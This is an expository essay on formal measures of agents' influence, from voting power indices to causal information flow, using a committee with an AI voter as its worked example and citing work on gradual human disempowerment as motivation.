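# Formal measures of how much influence agents have over future outcomes

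## What a measure of influence has to say, and a small example

A measure of influence assigns an agent a number according to how much its choices affect what happens. An agent is anything that can act in more than one way, such as a voter, a company, a robot or a bacterium. All such measures try to make the broad idea of influence precise, but they differ in what they count as an effect.

Several fields came to the problem separately. Voting theorists wanted to know how much say a council member has under a given rule. Artificial life researchers looked for a quantity that would lead a robot to prefer situations in which it has options. Philosophers and computer scientists who study causation ask who brought an outcome about, and AI safety researchers ask what a system could achieve or prevent. Their measures often give different results. Even within voting theory, Napel (2017), in *Voting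 Power*, points to a long and still incomplete list of rival indices. He defends having so many by borrowing the game theorist Robert Aumann's comparison to road maps and geological maps of the same country. That is a sensible attitude to start with, although there is also dispute about whether the measures all describe the same thing.

The dispute matters for AI because people could lose influence gradually, without a takeover, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) write in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there is no widely accepted metric for detecting such a loss. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that much of the writing on AI and "loss of control" never defines control.

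### The common setting

Nearly all the measures fit the same model. The world is in some state, each agent acts, and their actions, together with chance, determine the world's next state. This process then repeats.

A greenhouse with a vent can illustrate the basic terms. A *state* is a full description of everything the model represents, such as a temperature of 20 degrees with the vent shut. An *action* is something an agent can do in that state, such as opening the vent. A *policy* is a rule that specifies what the agent does in each situation, such as opening the vent whenever the temperature passes 25 degrees. The *horizon* is how far ahead one looks when counting outcomes. It can greatly change how much influence the agent is found to have, since opening the vent has a large effect on the temperature in an hour but hardly any on the temperature next month.

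In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) formalize this for one AI system and several humans. In each state *s*, the AI and every human each pick an action, and the world moves to a new state *s′* with probability Pr(*s′* | *s*, *a*), where *a* is the list of all their actions. The model has no external payoffs, and humans have only possible goals. A goal is a set of states in which it counts as attained, such as all states in which the temperature is between 18 and 24 degrees. This lets them ask how much a person could bring about without first finding out what the person wants.

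This example leaves two choices open, and the first is what to assume about other agents. Suppose the greenhouse also has an automatic heater whose policy is to restore the temperature to 20 degrees whatever happens. The gardener has the same vent as before but much less influence over the temperature. An agent's influence therefore depends on its surroundings, and anyone measuring it must decide whether to assume that other agents follow their actual policies, act at random, or work against the agent as effectively as they can.

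The other choice is the *outcome partition*, which sets which future states count as different outcomes. If a greenhouse can only be recorded as warm or cool, a gardener who controls its temperature with a vent has two outcomes to choose between. If the temperature is recorded to a tenth of a degree, the same gardener and vent may appear to have dozens.

Several of the measures use the *bit* as their unit. One bit distinguishes two equally likely possibilities, two bits four, and three bits eight. Heitzig and Potham apply the same scale to choice, so a person who can attain any one of *k* different goals for certain has log₂ *k* bits of power.

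When the possibilities are not equally likely, the relevant quantity is *entropy*, the average uncertainty about which one will occur. If the possibilities have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, then

H = −(*p*₁ log₂ *p*₁ + *p*₂ log₂ *p*₂ + …).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because one can usually guess the result.

*Mutual information* is how many bits knowing one variable tells you, on average, about another. For an action *A* and a later state *S′* it is the entropy of *S′* minus the entropy that remains once one knows *A*:

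I(*A*; *S′*) = H(*S′*) − H(*S′* | *A*).

Say the gardener tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to open the vent. The evening is cool nine times in ten when the vent is open and warm nine times in ten when it is shut. An observer who doesn't know whether the vent is open has 1 bit of uncertainty about the evening. Learning this leaves about 0.47 bits, so the action carries about 0.53 bits of information about the evening. If the vent jams, that figure drops to zero.

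Mutual information also drops to zero if the vent works perfectly but the gardener opens it every day, because an observer can learn nothing from an action that never varies. If the gardener stops using the coin and opens the vent only when the sky is clear, the vent's position will carry information about the evening that comes from the sun rather than the vent. Mutual information measures how closely two things are associated under some pattern of behaviour, so using it to measure influence requires specifying the pattern and making sure that nothing else is driving both.

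### Potential and exercised influence

The gardener who opens the vent every day could make the evenings warm but never does. *Potential influence* is the difference an agent could make with the choices open to it, whether or not it uses them. *Exercised influence* is the difference the agent's actual choices made to what happened.

Most of the literature measures potential influence. Felsenthal and Machover (2004), in *Voting Power Measurement*, describe one standard notion of voting power as a voter's potential influence over whether proposals pass. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, state that their quantity measures an agent's ability to change its future, not whether it is doing so. The philosopher Pablo Gilabert puts the idea more generally in *A Broad Definition of Agential Power*, where he says that agents have power over an outcome to the extent that they can voluntarily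 determine whether it occurs.

A measure of potential influence needs to account for what the agent knows and how well it chooses. The forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* gives the example of an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without explaining the buttons. In one sense this person can now do almost anything, but in the sense that matters to them, not much has changed. A measure that ignored their knowledge and choices would still count them as having gained enormous influence.

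Measuring exercised influence raises a different problem. Abizadeh and Vetta (2021), in *A Recursive Measure of Voting Power that Satisfies Reasonable Postulates*, consider three people who vote under majority rule and all vote yes. If any one of them had voted no, the motion would still have passed two to one, so none of them was *pivotal* (able to change the result by changing only their own vote). If exercising influence literally means making a difference, nobody exercised any, yet the motion passed because these people voted for it. Abizadeh and Vetta conclude that exercising power is a broader notion than being pivotal. One could also keep the literal reading and accept that the three made a difference together but not individually. Either way, measuring what an agent could do does not determine how much credit it gets for what happened.

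### Amounts and shares

Suppose a three-person committee can pass motions either by unanimity or by majority. Under unanimity, a member's vote changes the result in only one of the four ways the other two can vote, when both say yes. Under majority rule, it changes the result in two of the four, when the others split. Each member therefore has twice as many chances to change the result under majority rule. But the members are interchangeable, so each one's *share* of the total is a third under both rules. Felsenthal and Machover use a comparison of this kind to argue against an index that can only express shares.

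They attribute the problem to a confusion between two ideas that are both called power. One is a voter's expected share of a fixed prize that the winners divide among themselves. Because the prize is fixed, a larger share for one voter means less for the others. The other idea is influence over the result, which need not have a fixed total. When the committee switches from unanimity to majority rule, all three members gain influence. All three could also lose nearly all their influence, for example to a court that strikes down most of their decisions, and each member's share of the total would still be one third.

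For people and AI systems, the two readings can move in opposite directions. If AI gave people many new options but AI systems gained even more, people's amount of influence would rise but their share would fall. Kulveit and colleagues therefore separate absolute from relative disempowerment. Which of the two should worry people depends partly on values, so it can't be settled by a formula.

### Influence and success

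An agent can get what it wants without influencing the outcome. *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund 2005) sets out the political theorist Brian Barry's definitions. An agent's *luck* is how likely it is to get its way if it makes no effort, and its *decisiveness* is how much making an effort adds to that chance. Someone who has an 80% chance of getting what they want without trying and an 85% chance if they try is very successful but not very decisive. For Barry, an agent has more power the more opposition it can overcome. If Mexico's interests happen to coincide with those of the United States more often than Costa Rica's do, that makes Mexico luckier than Costa Rica, but not more powerful.

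Voting theory makes it easy to compute the gap between how often voters get the result they want and how often they affect it. Suppose everyone in a large assembly votes by tossing a fair coin. A member whose vote can never affect the result will still agree with it half the time. This share rises when members tend to agree. Kirsch (2017), in *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems*, works out a case in which all voters share a leaning, equally likely to fall anywhere from strongly against to strongly in favour, and each votes independently according to it. With 101 voters and majority rule, each voter is on the winning side about 75% of the time and pivotal about 1% of the time. A bystander who shared the leaning but had no vote would agree with the result about as often as the voters do.

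How often people get what they want is poor evidence of how much influence they have. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a large-scale case in which humans remain numerous and prosperous but permanently lose meaningful influence over the direction of civilization. Any measure based on welfare, or on how often people approve of what happens, would fail to detect that loss.

Lukes and Haglund do not accept that luck and power can be separated so clearly. They mainly criticize Keith Dowding, who extended Barry's idea to groups that are "systematically lucky", such as capitalists whose interests politicians look after without being asked. They reply that a match between interests and outcomes that recurs year after year is not an accident. Politicians attend to investors partly because of what investors would do otherwise. Powerful groups can also shape what other people believe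 and want, so that opposition never forms.

The definitions above cover the point about investors. If politicians comply because of what investors could do, the investors have potential influence, and an observer who counts only their lobbying will miss it. Shaped beliefs are harder to accommodate, because a measure that takes everyone's wishes as given will classify manufactured agreement as luck.

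### The committee

I will use one small example to test every measure from here on. A committee has five members: an AI system with three votes and four people with one vote each. A motion passes if it gets at least four of the seven votes. All five members vote yes or no at the same time. Voting theorists write this as [4; 3, 1, 1, 1, 1], with the number of votes needed (the *quota*) before the semicolon and each member's votes after it.

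A *coalition* is a set of members who vote the same way, and it wins if its votes reach the quota. Here the AI system wins if any one person votes with it, while the people can win without it only if all four vote together. The five members can vote yes or no in 32 ways, and the motion passes in 16 of them. In 15 of those, the AI system and at least one person vote yes. In the other, all four people vote yes and the AI system votes no.

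In terms of the common setting, each member has two actions, the horizon is a single step, and there are two outcomes. Chance can affect the outcome only through how the members vote. If all five voted by tossing fair coins, the motion would pass exactly half the time, so the outcome would have an entropy of 1 bit.

The example leaves out much of what gives real committee members their influence. The AI system cannot draft the motions, argue for them or trade favours. Napel warns that rhetorical skill, friendships and alignments of interest may well outweigh the voting rule in an actual decision. The simplicity is still useful, because anyone can check the arithmetic and any disagreement between two measures must come from the measures themselves.

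The most obvious starting point is each voter's share of the votes. The AI system has 3/7, or 43%, and each person has 1/7, or 14%.

These shares, including the AI system's 43%, stay the same whatever the quota, even though the quota greatly changes what the AI system can do. This is a reason to doubt that the shares measure influence. With a quota of seven, every member can block any motion but none can do more than that, so the AI system's two extra votes make no difference. With a quota of four, the AI system needs one ally to pass a motion, and with a quota of three it can pass any motion alone.

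Napel gives an example in which members with very different shares of the votes have equal influence. Three members of a council hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and no one can do so alone, so the member with 15% is in the same position as the member with 48%. If instead two members have two votes each, a third has one, and a motion needs four votes to pass, the third member holds a fifth of the votes but can never affect the result.

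Felsenthal and Machover credit Luther Martin, a Maryland delegate to the American Constitutional Convention of 1787, with recognizing that voting power can differ from number of votes, long before anyone had a theory of it. Martin feared that the large states would have even more power in the House of Representatives than their numbers suggested. In a pamphlet the following year, he argued against equating voting power with votes and made a rough attempt to measure voting power. He was right about the general point but wrong about the large states. Felsenthal and Machover add that, by a standard modern index, the power of the thirteen states, each voting as a bloc, would have been almost exactly proportional to their votes.

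## Influence as the chance of casting the deciding vote

A vote affects the result only if it is pivotal, meaning that changing it would change the result. On this view, a member's influence is measured by counting how often their vote is pivotal across all the ways the other members could vote. The count requires knowing only the voting rule, not what the members want, how well they argue or who their friends are, so anyone can do it before the body meets.

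The count also gives sensible answers where vote shares mislead. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, use the example of the Council of Ministers of what is now the European Union. From 1958 to 1972, its main voting rule gave France, Germany and Italy four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one, and a proposal needed 12 votes to pass. Every other member had an even number of votes, so their votes for a proposal could never total 11, and Luxembourg, with about 6% of the votes, could never affect the outcome.

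### Penrose and Banzhaf

Lionel Penrose, a British psychiatrist and geneticist, published the first systematic measure of this kind in 1946. He started from success. Suppose every member votes by tossing a fair coin, and let *r* be the probability that a given member ends up on the winning side. Since even a member with no influence wins half the time, Penrose subtracted the luck. In the version he settled on in 1952, a member's voting power is

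ψ = 2*r* − 1,

which runs from 0 for a member who never matters to 1 for a dictator.

This turns out to be the probability of being pivotal. When a member is pivotal, the result goes whichever way they vote, so they are certain to win. When they are not, the coin puts them on the winning side half the time. So *r* = ψ + (1 − ψ)/2, which rearranges to Penrose's formula. With *n* members, the others can vote in 2ⁿ⁻¹ ways, and

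ψ = (number of those ways in which the member is pivotal) / 2ⁿ⁻¹.

In the committee example, the AI system has three votes and a motion needs four. Its vote decides the result if one, two or three of the four people vote yes, because the motion then passes only with the AI system's support. This happens in 4 + 6 + 4 = 14 of the 16 ways the people can vote, so ψ is 0.875. A person is pivotal only if the other members cast exactly three yes votes. This happens if the AI system votes yes and the other three people vote no, or if the AI system votes no and the other three people vote yes. These are 2 of the 16 ways the other members can vote, so ψ is 0.125 for each person.

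Felsenthal and Machover give these numbers a concrete meaning with a bet they trace to the philosopher Peter Morriss. You will gain £1 million if a motion passes and lose £1 million if it fails, and you know nothing about how the members will vote. If a member offers to sell you their vote, it is worth exactly ψ million pounds to you, so you should pay up to £875,000 for the AI system's three votes and up to £125,000 for a person's one.

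The American lawyer John Banzhaf came up with much the same measure in 1965 without knowing of Penrose's work, which almost everyone had forgotten. Banzhaf cared about fairness between voters and therefore about the ratio of one voter's power to another's. His followers turned the ratios into shares by dividing each member's ψ by the total:

β = ψ / (sum of everyone's ψ).

This is the normalized Banzhaf index. It gives the AI system 14/22, or 64%, and each person 2/22, or 9%. The AI system has three times as many votes as a person but is pivotal seven times as often.

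When the rule changes, these shares can move in the opposite direction to members' power. Felsenthal and Machover give an example with four members, where three have one vote each, the fourth has none, and a motion needs three votes to pass. Each voting member has a ψ of 1/4 and a share of 1/3. If the fourth member gains a vote and the quota stays at three, the original three become pivotal more often, so their ψ rises to 3/8, but their shares fall to 1/4.

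Banzhaf's best-known case was the board of supervisors of Nassau County, New York. As he described it, six supervisors had 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a measure needed 16 of the 30 to pass. Any two of the three largest had at least 16 votes between them, while one of them together with all three smaller members had at most 14. A measure therefore passed exactly when at least two of the three largest supported it. The supervisors for Oyster Bay, Glen Cove and Long Beach had no power, although their districts held about 16% of the population.

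By one account, Banzhaf had the rule wrong. The county had cut the town of Hempstead's original allocation of votes but kept the old threshold, so a measure needed 19 votes. The two Hempstead supervisors, with 18 votes between them, would then have needed at least one other supervisor's support. With a quota of 19, Oyster Bay (three votes) has the same ψ as North Hempstead (seven votes), 9/32, while Glen Cove and Long Beach have 1/32 each. A small mistake about the rule can therefore determine whether the count shows an injustice. A New York court ruled against the system in 1968 for nearly the opposite reason, that Hempstead had most of the county's people but not most of the votes.

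### Shapley and Shubik

Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik had proposed a different average in 1954. Imagine the members joining a coalition one at a time, in random order. The pivotal member is the one whose votes bring the total up to the quota. A member's Shapley–Shubik index is the fraction of all *n*! orderings in which that member is pivotal:

φ = Σ *s*! (*n* − *s* − 1)! / *n*!,

where the sum runs over every losing coalition that the member would turn into a winning one, and *s* is the size of that coalition before the member joins.

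The committee's five members can join in 120 orders. If the AI system comes first, its three votes fall short of the quota, and if it comes last, the four people have already reached the quota. It is pivotal in second, third or fourth place, which covers 72 of the 120 orders, or 60%. Each of the four people is pivotal in 12 orders, or 10%.

The Banzhaf count gives each *pattern* of votes among the other members the same weight. The Shapley–Shubik count gives each *number* of yes votes among them the same weight. For the AI system, the difference looks like this:

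| People voting yes | Patterns | Does the AI system's vote decide? | Weight in ψ | Weight in φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | No | 1/16 | 1/5 |
| 1 | 4 | Yes | 4/16 | 1/5 |
| 2 | 6 | Yes | 6/16 | 1/5 |
| 3 | 4 | Yes | 4/16 | 1/5 |
| 4 | 1 | No | 1/16 | 1/5 |

The AI system's votes make no difference when the people are unanimous. They are unanimous one time in eight if each votes by coin toss, and two times in five in the Shapley–Shubik count.

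In 1977 Philip Straffin derived the same index without orderings, by assuming that all members share a leaning of unknown strength, as in Kirsch's example of 101 voters. The AI system's 60% is its chance of being pivotal if the members share such a leaning, and its 87.5% is its chance if they vote independently. If the four people always voted as a bloc, its chance would be zero.

The two averages can differ by much more. If one shareholder in a company has 400 of the 1,000 shares, 600 others have one each, and a resolution needs a majority, the Shapley–Shubik index gives the large shareholder about 67%. If the 600 instead vote by tossing coins, close to 300 of them will vote yes, and the large shareholder's chance of being pivotal is virtually 100%. Felsenthal and Machover cite work by Dennis Leech on similar companies, which found that the Banzhaf figures for large shareholders agreed much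 better with expert opinion than the Shapley–Shubik figures did. This is some evidence for the independent model when many small voters have no way to coordinate.

### Coleman

Both measures combine the ability to get a motion passed with the ability to stop one. The sociologist James Coleman separated them. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, begins with the body as a whole. Its power to act, *A*, is the fraction of all vote patterns in which a motion passes. A member's power to *prevent* action is the probability that the member is pivotal given that the motion passes, and the power to *initiate* action is the same probability given that it fails. In terms of Penrose's measure,

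power to prevent = ψ / 2*A*, and power to initiate = ψ / 2(1 − *A*).

With a quota of four, the committee passes exactly half of all motions, so both of Coleman's figures equal ψ. With a quota of five, the two figures differ. The AI system now needs two people to pass a motion, and the four people can't pass one without it. Motions pass in 11 of the 32 voting patterns. The AI system's power to prevent is 1, since it has a veto, and its power to initiate is 11/21, or 0.52. Each person's power to prevent is 3/11 (0.27), and their power to initiate is 1/7 (0.14).

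Although the AI system has gained a veto, its ψ has fallen from 0.875 to 0.69, while each person's has risen from 0.125 to 0.19. The higher quota lets the people stop more of what the AI system wants, but the committee also does less, and the AI system can now block things that all four people support, so whether the change is better for the people depends on what they are worried about.

### The square-root law

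Penrose was writing just after the founding of the United Nations and wanted to know how many votes each country should have in a world assembly. Suppose a country has *N* = 2*m* + 1 voters, who decide by majority how their delegate votes. One voter is pivotal if the other 2*m* split evenly. If everyone tosses a coin, the probability of this is

C(2*m*, *m*) / 2²ᵐ ≈ 1/√(π*m*) ≈ √(2/(π*N*)),

where C(2*m*, *m*) is the number of ways to choose which *m* of the other voters say yes. With 101 voters it is about 8%. In a country with four times as many people, a citizen is half as likely to decide how the delegate votes.

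A citizen's influence on the assembly is this probability multiplied by the delegate's own ψ. To give all citizens equal influence, each delegate's ψ should be proportional to √*N*. For example, a country with four times the population of another should have twice the voting power. If it had four times the voting power, each of its citizens would have twice as much influence as a citizen of the other country.

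The law concerns the delegates' power, which isn't the same as the number of votes they cast. Penrose argued that the two become nearly proportional when an assembly has many members and none of them has a large share of the votes. His proof was faulty, but the result holds in a wide variety of cases.

### Influence and prizes

Felsenthal and Machover distinguish *I-power*, which is influence over the result, from *P-power*, which is a share of a fixed prize. They argue that Penrose was measuring I-power and that Shapley and Shubik were measuring P-power.

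The two ideas fit different situations. If members vote to win a share of a prize, they need to agree beforehand on who will get what, and with a secret ballot they can't check that the others kept the agreement. Influence requires no deal, because people who favour a proposal end up on the same side without one. A prize also goes only to the winners, whereas a law applies even to those who voted against it. Coleman had similarly objected that groups usually decide whether to take some action, and the winners can rarely divide the consequences of an action as they like.

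This distinction affects how to read current results. *Enriching the Felsenthal index with a priori unions for decision-making processes* (Mascareñas-Pazos, Lorenzo-Freire and Alonso-Meijide, 2025) studies the International Monetary Fund, whose member countries have votes according to their financial contributions. It uses an index that Felsenthal later proposed for P-power. The index assumes that only the winning coalitions with the fewest members will form, that each is equally likely, and that the members of the one that forms split the prize equally. In the committee with the AI system, the smallest winning coalitions consist of the AI system and one person, so the AI system gets 50% and each person 12.5%.

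The study covered 188 countries on the Fund's Board of Governors and used their votes as of March 2025. Passing a decision by simple majority requires at least nine countries. Only 77 countries have an index above zero, and the top six hold 66% of the total. The United States has far more votes than Japan, China or Germany, but its index is no higher than theirs.

These scores would be strange as a description of influence. The United States scores the same as Germany because the index divides the prize equally within each coalition. The other 111 countries score zero because they never belong to a winning coalition of nine, but a country outside all of those coalitions can still cast the deciding vote in a larger one. Their zeros therefore differ from Luxembourg's, which meant that its vote could never matter.

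I-power is the relevant notion for studying who steers collective decisions. Felsenthal and Machover even doubt that anyone can give P-power a consistent mathematical form. That criticism does not apply to the Shapley–Shubik index if, following Straffin, one interprets it as the chance of being pivotal when members tend to vote the same way.

### Whether votes are like coin tosses

Real voters don't toss coins, and *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) used election results to test whether assuming that they do causes any harm. If voters chose independently, as if by tossing coins, large electorates would produce very close elections, just as the share of heads in a million tosses is very close to a half. The typical margin, as a percentage of the vote, would shrink in proportion to *n*^(−0.5), where *n* is the number of voters, so quadrupling the electorate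 would halve the margin.

In the state results of every US presidential election from 1960 to 2000, the best-fitting exponent relating the margin to the number of voters was −0.16, so a state with four times the voters tended to have a margin only about a fifth smaller. Elections to state legislatures, both houses of Congress and European national parliaments also gave exponents closer to 0 than to −0.5.

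Gelman and colleagues showed why with a simulation. They took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted the figures so that every election was a national tie, and shuffled the districts at random into artificial states. The exponent became −0.494, almost exactly what coin tossing predicts. So the theory fails because voters' opinions move together across states and the whole country. A scandal or a recession shifts millions of votes at once, and adding more voters doesn't average that shift away.

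This undermines the square-root law. If margins hardly depend on the size of the electorate, a citizen's chance of being pivotal is roughly proportional to 1/*N* rather than 1/√*N*. In 2000 California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont. If every voter had tossed a coin, a Californian would have been about a sixth as likely as a Vermonter to decide their state's result. Under the 1/*N* rule, the Californian would have been one thirty-eighth as likely, so giving states votes in proportion to their population is basically fair, and square-root weights would give large states too few.

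Defenders reply that the standard measures were never meant as forecasts. Coleman states that an analysis of the power given by the rules cannot by itself predict behaviour. Felsenthal and Machover say the measures are mainly useful for designing and judging constitutions. They argue that a constitution should not depend on who agrees with whom this year, so its designers should ignore such facts and treat all vote patterns as equally likely. They add that nobody knows what the issues or alliances will be over the long term, so equal chances are the best estimate available.

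The philosophical basis for treating all vote patterns as equally likely is the *principle of insufficient reason*, by which possibilities get equal probability when we have no reason to favour any of them. The economist Max Albert objected that philosophers had discredited the principle long ago. Felsenthal and Machover answer that it leads to contradictions only when there are infinitely many possibilities. A committee of five has only 32 vote patterns, all distinct and none divisible into smaller cases.

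This answers the charge of contradiction, but it does not establish that the patterns are equally likely. Treating them as equally likely assumes that one member's vote gives no information about another's. The election data consistently contradict this assumption, across many decades and kinds of election. We can know that people will swing together without knowing which way. The shared-leaning model is just as impartial between yes and no, and between one member and another, yet it gives the AI system a 60% chance of casting the deciding vote instead of 87.5%.

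I think the defence works only for some conclusions. Luxembourg had no influence however people voted, and the AI system is pivotal unless the people are unanimous. Both facts follow from the voting rule alone. Exact values of ψ, and advice such as the square-root law, also depend on a model of behaviour, and designers who want to equalize people's real chances of being pivotal need a model that resembles real voting.

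*Standard Voting Power Indices Work* reports an experiment in which people with different blocks of votes bargained in online chat rooms, under conditions meant to remove most political forces other than vote trading. Two standard indices reflected the power that the blocks gave their holders, while other indices and simple vote shares did not. This supports the two indices as descriptions of bargaining strength, but the experiment didn't test how closely large electorates divide.

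### What the other members want

Even a better model of how votes move together would leave out what particular members are known to want. Suppose one person on the committee supports every motion of a certain kind and another opposes them all. Such a motion gets at least four votes and passes if the AI system casts its three votes for it, and otherwise gets at most three and fails. The AI system therefore decides every motion of this kind, and the two remaining people decide none, although the voting rule has not changed.

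In 2004, Stefan Napel and Mika Widgrén proposed measuring a member's power by how sensitive the outcome is to a change in that member's behaviour or wishes, given what the others want and how the procedure works. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler replied in *The Impossibility of a Preference-Based Power Index* (2005). They argue that power is an ability, which people have whether or not they want to use it, and that if a member's power changed whenever their wishes did, it would no longer be an ability.

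Braham and Holler are right that a measure of potential influence should ignore a member's own wishes, since a person who opposes every motion could still vote yes tomorrow. But the other members' wishes are part of the situation a member faces. If two colleagues are certain to vote opposite ways, the AI system can decide the matter alone. Someone writing the committee's rules should probably ignore the other members' wishes, since the members and their opinions will change, but someone affected by next week's decisions should take them into account.

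The two approaches are also compatible. In *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power*, Felsenthal and Machover (2001) show that a family of "strategic" measures, which take account of preferences, generalizes the Banzhaf measure. They regard this as a test for any theory of actual voting power, which should give the same result as a measure based on the voting rule alone when there is no information about preferences or relationships. The harder problem is getting that information, because people's preferences and their strength can rarely be measured very accurately.

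### Who sets the agenda

The political scientists Geoffrey Garrett and George Tsebelis and the practitioner Axel Moberg objected to applying power indices to the EU's Council of Ministers because a vote is often the last step of a long process. The European Commission drafts the proposals, which then go back and forth between institutions, so the ministers' final vote may be a formality.

Felsenthal and Machover reply that one can combine the voting rules of several bodies into one rule and compute power for the whole. They also regard the negotiations as a series of informal polls, in which everyone knows how a vote would turn out.

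The first reply works in the committee example. Suppose a motion can reach a vote only with the AI system's consent. Passing a motion now requires the AI system and at least one person, so the four people can no longer pass one by themselves. The AI system is pivotal in 15 of 16 cases instead of 14, and each person is pivotal in 1 instead of 2. The index correctly shows that the AI system's control of the agenda has halved each person's influence.

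But this treats control of the agenda only as the power to allow or block a vote. A member who writes the proposals can also look for the version it likes best that still attracts a fourth vote. This choice does not appear when the only outcomes are "pass" and "fail", so two committees with identical values of ψ could end up with very different laws, depending on who drafted them. A better model of the voters would not fix this, because the problem comes from the outcome partition.

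### Credit without a deciding vote

Another objection is that voters can have influence without being pivotal. To deal with cases like the unanimous three-person vote, Abizadeh and Vetta propose a *recursive measure*, which gives partial credit to voters on the winning side who were not pivotal.

For each possible way the members might vote, a member gets a score α:

- 1, if the member is pivotal;
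- 0, if the member is on the losing side;
- otherwise, the average of the member's scores in all the cases that differ by one winner changing sides without changing the result.

The measure is the average of α over all vote patterns, weighted by probability. The scores can also be understood more intuitively by imagining that members of the winning side defect one at a time, at random, for as long as the result stays the same. A member's score is the chance that they become pivotal before they defect. In the 3–0 vote, one voter defects, leaving a 2–1 result in which both remaining yes voters are pivotal. Each of the three has a two-thirds chance of being one of those two, so each scores 2/3.

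On the committee, the AI system's score changes only when everyone votes the same way. If all five vote yes, there is a 4/5 probability that the first defector is one of the four people, which would make the AI system pivotal. It therefore scores 0.8, and the same if all five vote no. Its total over the 32 patterns is 28 + 1.6 = 29.6, and its average is 0.925. The people's scores rise far more, because they are often on a winning side that didn't need them. When the AI system and two people vote yes, for example, each of those people scores 1/2. Over all the patterns, a person averages 0.306, compared with a ψ of 0.125. The AI system's score is now about three times a person's instead of seven times.

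Abizadeh and Vetta prove that their measure meets several conditions expected of any measure of voting power. For instance, members who can never be pivotal get zero, and a member never loses power by receiving someone else's votes. They concede that other measures could meet the same conditions, so the case for theirs rests mainly on the idea of partial causation. They reject the view that unanimous voters cause the result only as a group, because they find it implausible that a group could be a cause if none of its members played a causal role.

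Even if they are right, the recursive measure measures something different from Penrose's. The people's scores more than double, although none of them gains a new opportunity to change a result. If the committee passes a harmful motion with five votes, the recursive scores are a reasonable starting point for dividing the responsibility. But someone deciding whether to try persuading one person to switch needs to know how often the switch would change the outcome, which is still two times in sixteen.

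## Influence as causal contribution to an outcome

It is a causal question whether a motion would still have passed if one member had voted differently. In a committee, the answer follows from the voting rule. In other settings, there is usually no written rule connecting agents' actions to outcomes, so causal theorists use a model of how things affect one another. Some measures built on such models average the difference an agent's choices would make to future outcomes. Others grade how much each agent contributed to an outcome that has already occurred.

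### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* consists of variables and equations that describe how each variable depends on the others. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, uses the example of a forest fire. The variable *L* is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it doesn't. Likewise, *M* is 1 if an arsonist drops a lit match, and *F* is 1 if the forest burns. If either lightning or a match is enough to start a fire, the equation is *F* = max(*L*, *M*). If the wood is so wet that a fire needs both, it is *F* = min(*L*, *M*). The equations work in one direction only, so if a volcano sets the forest alight, it doesn't follow that anyone dropped a match.

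An *intervention* sets a variable from outside the model. To find out what would happen without the match, one replaces whatever normally determines *M* with *M* = 0 and leaves the other equations unchanged. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the resulting probability of a fire is P(*F* = 1 | do(*M* = 0)). It can differ from the conditional probability P(*F* = 1 | *M* = 0), which is how often the forest burns when nobody happens to drop a match.

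If a gardener opens a greenhouse vent only when the sky is clear, the probability of a given temperature conditional on the vent being open reflects the effects of both the vent and the sun. Intervening means opening the vent regardless of the weather, so any remaining difference in temperature must come from the vent.

Two people can agree on the definition of a cause and still disagree about what caused an outcome, because they have modeled the situation with different variables or equations. Halpern regards this as an advantage, since it moves the argument to which model better represents the world. But any measure built on a causal model therefore depends on the choice of variables and equations, and some of the results below change a great deal with that choice.

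The committee can be described this way, with the five votes and the result as its variables. The motion passes if the yes votes total at least four. For now, no member's vote affects anyone else's.

### The average effect of a vote

The simplest forward-looking measure is the *average causal effect*. For a cause *X* and an outcome *Y* that can each be 0 or 1, it is

ACE = P(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 1)) − P(*Y* = 1 | do(*X* = 0)).

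Suppose each committee member votes by tossing a fair coin, and someone then sets the AI system's vote from outside. If they set it to yes, the motion passes unless all four people vote no, so it passes with probability 15/16. If they set it to no, the motion passes only if all four people vote yes, which has probability 1/16. The average causal effect of the AI system's vote is 15/16 − 1/16, or 7/8. The same calculation for one person's vote gives 9/16 − 7/16, or 1/8.

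These equal the members' chances of being pivotal. With the other votes held fixed, switching a member's vote from no to yes either turns a failure into a pass, an effect of 1, or changes nothing, an effect of 0. The member is pivotal in the first case, so the average effect is the probability of being pivotal. Under these assumptions, Penrose's measure is therefore an average causal effect.

The match holds only if a yes vote never hurts a motion and switching one vote leaves the others unchanged. Without the first condition, effects can cancel. An action that brings about an outcome in half of all situations and prevents it in the other half has an average effect of zero, even though it makes a difference every time. The average effect is also zero when an action changes outcomes but not their mean. For example, the gardener's vent would have no average effect on the temperature if it made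 evenings either much hotter or much colder than usual, equally often and by equal amounts.

### Causal effects in bits

Mutual information picks up effects of this kind, because it registers any change in the probabilities of the outcomes. Its weakness is that it also registers associations that have nothing to do with influence, such as the one between the vent and the sun. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, remove these by computing it from interventions. Their *information flow* from *X* to *Y* is

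I(*X* → *Y*) = Σ P(*x*) P(*y* | do(*x*)) log₂ [P(*y* | do(*x*)) / Σ P(*x′*) P(*y* | do(*x′*))],

where the outer sum runs over all values of *x* and *y*, and the sum in the denominator over all values *x′* of *X*. It is the mutual information that one would find if *X* took its usual values with their usual frequencies, but someone outside the system were choosing them. One can also fix other variables from outside at the same time, to see what *X* contributes when they can't carry the effect.

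Ay and Polani illustrate the need for interventions with two devices that each show 0 or 1 and start in opposite states, chosen at random. In one version, each device copies what the other has just shown. In the other, each reverses its own state regardless of the other. Both versions produce the same alternating pattern, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. *Transfer entropy*, a common measure of how much one device's past helps predict the other's next state once the other's own past is known, is zero in both. The information flow is 1 bit when the devices copy each other and zero when they don't, but finding this difference requires already knowing the mechanism or being able to interfere with it.

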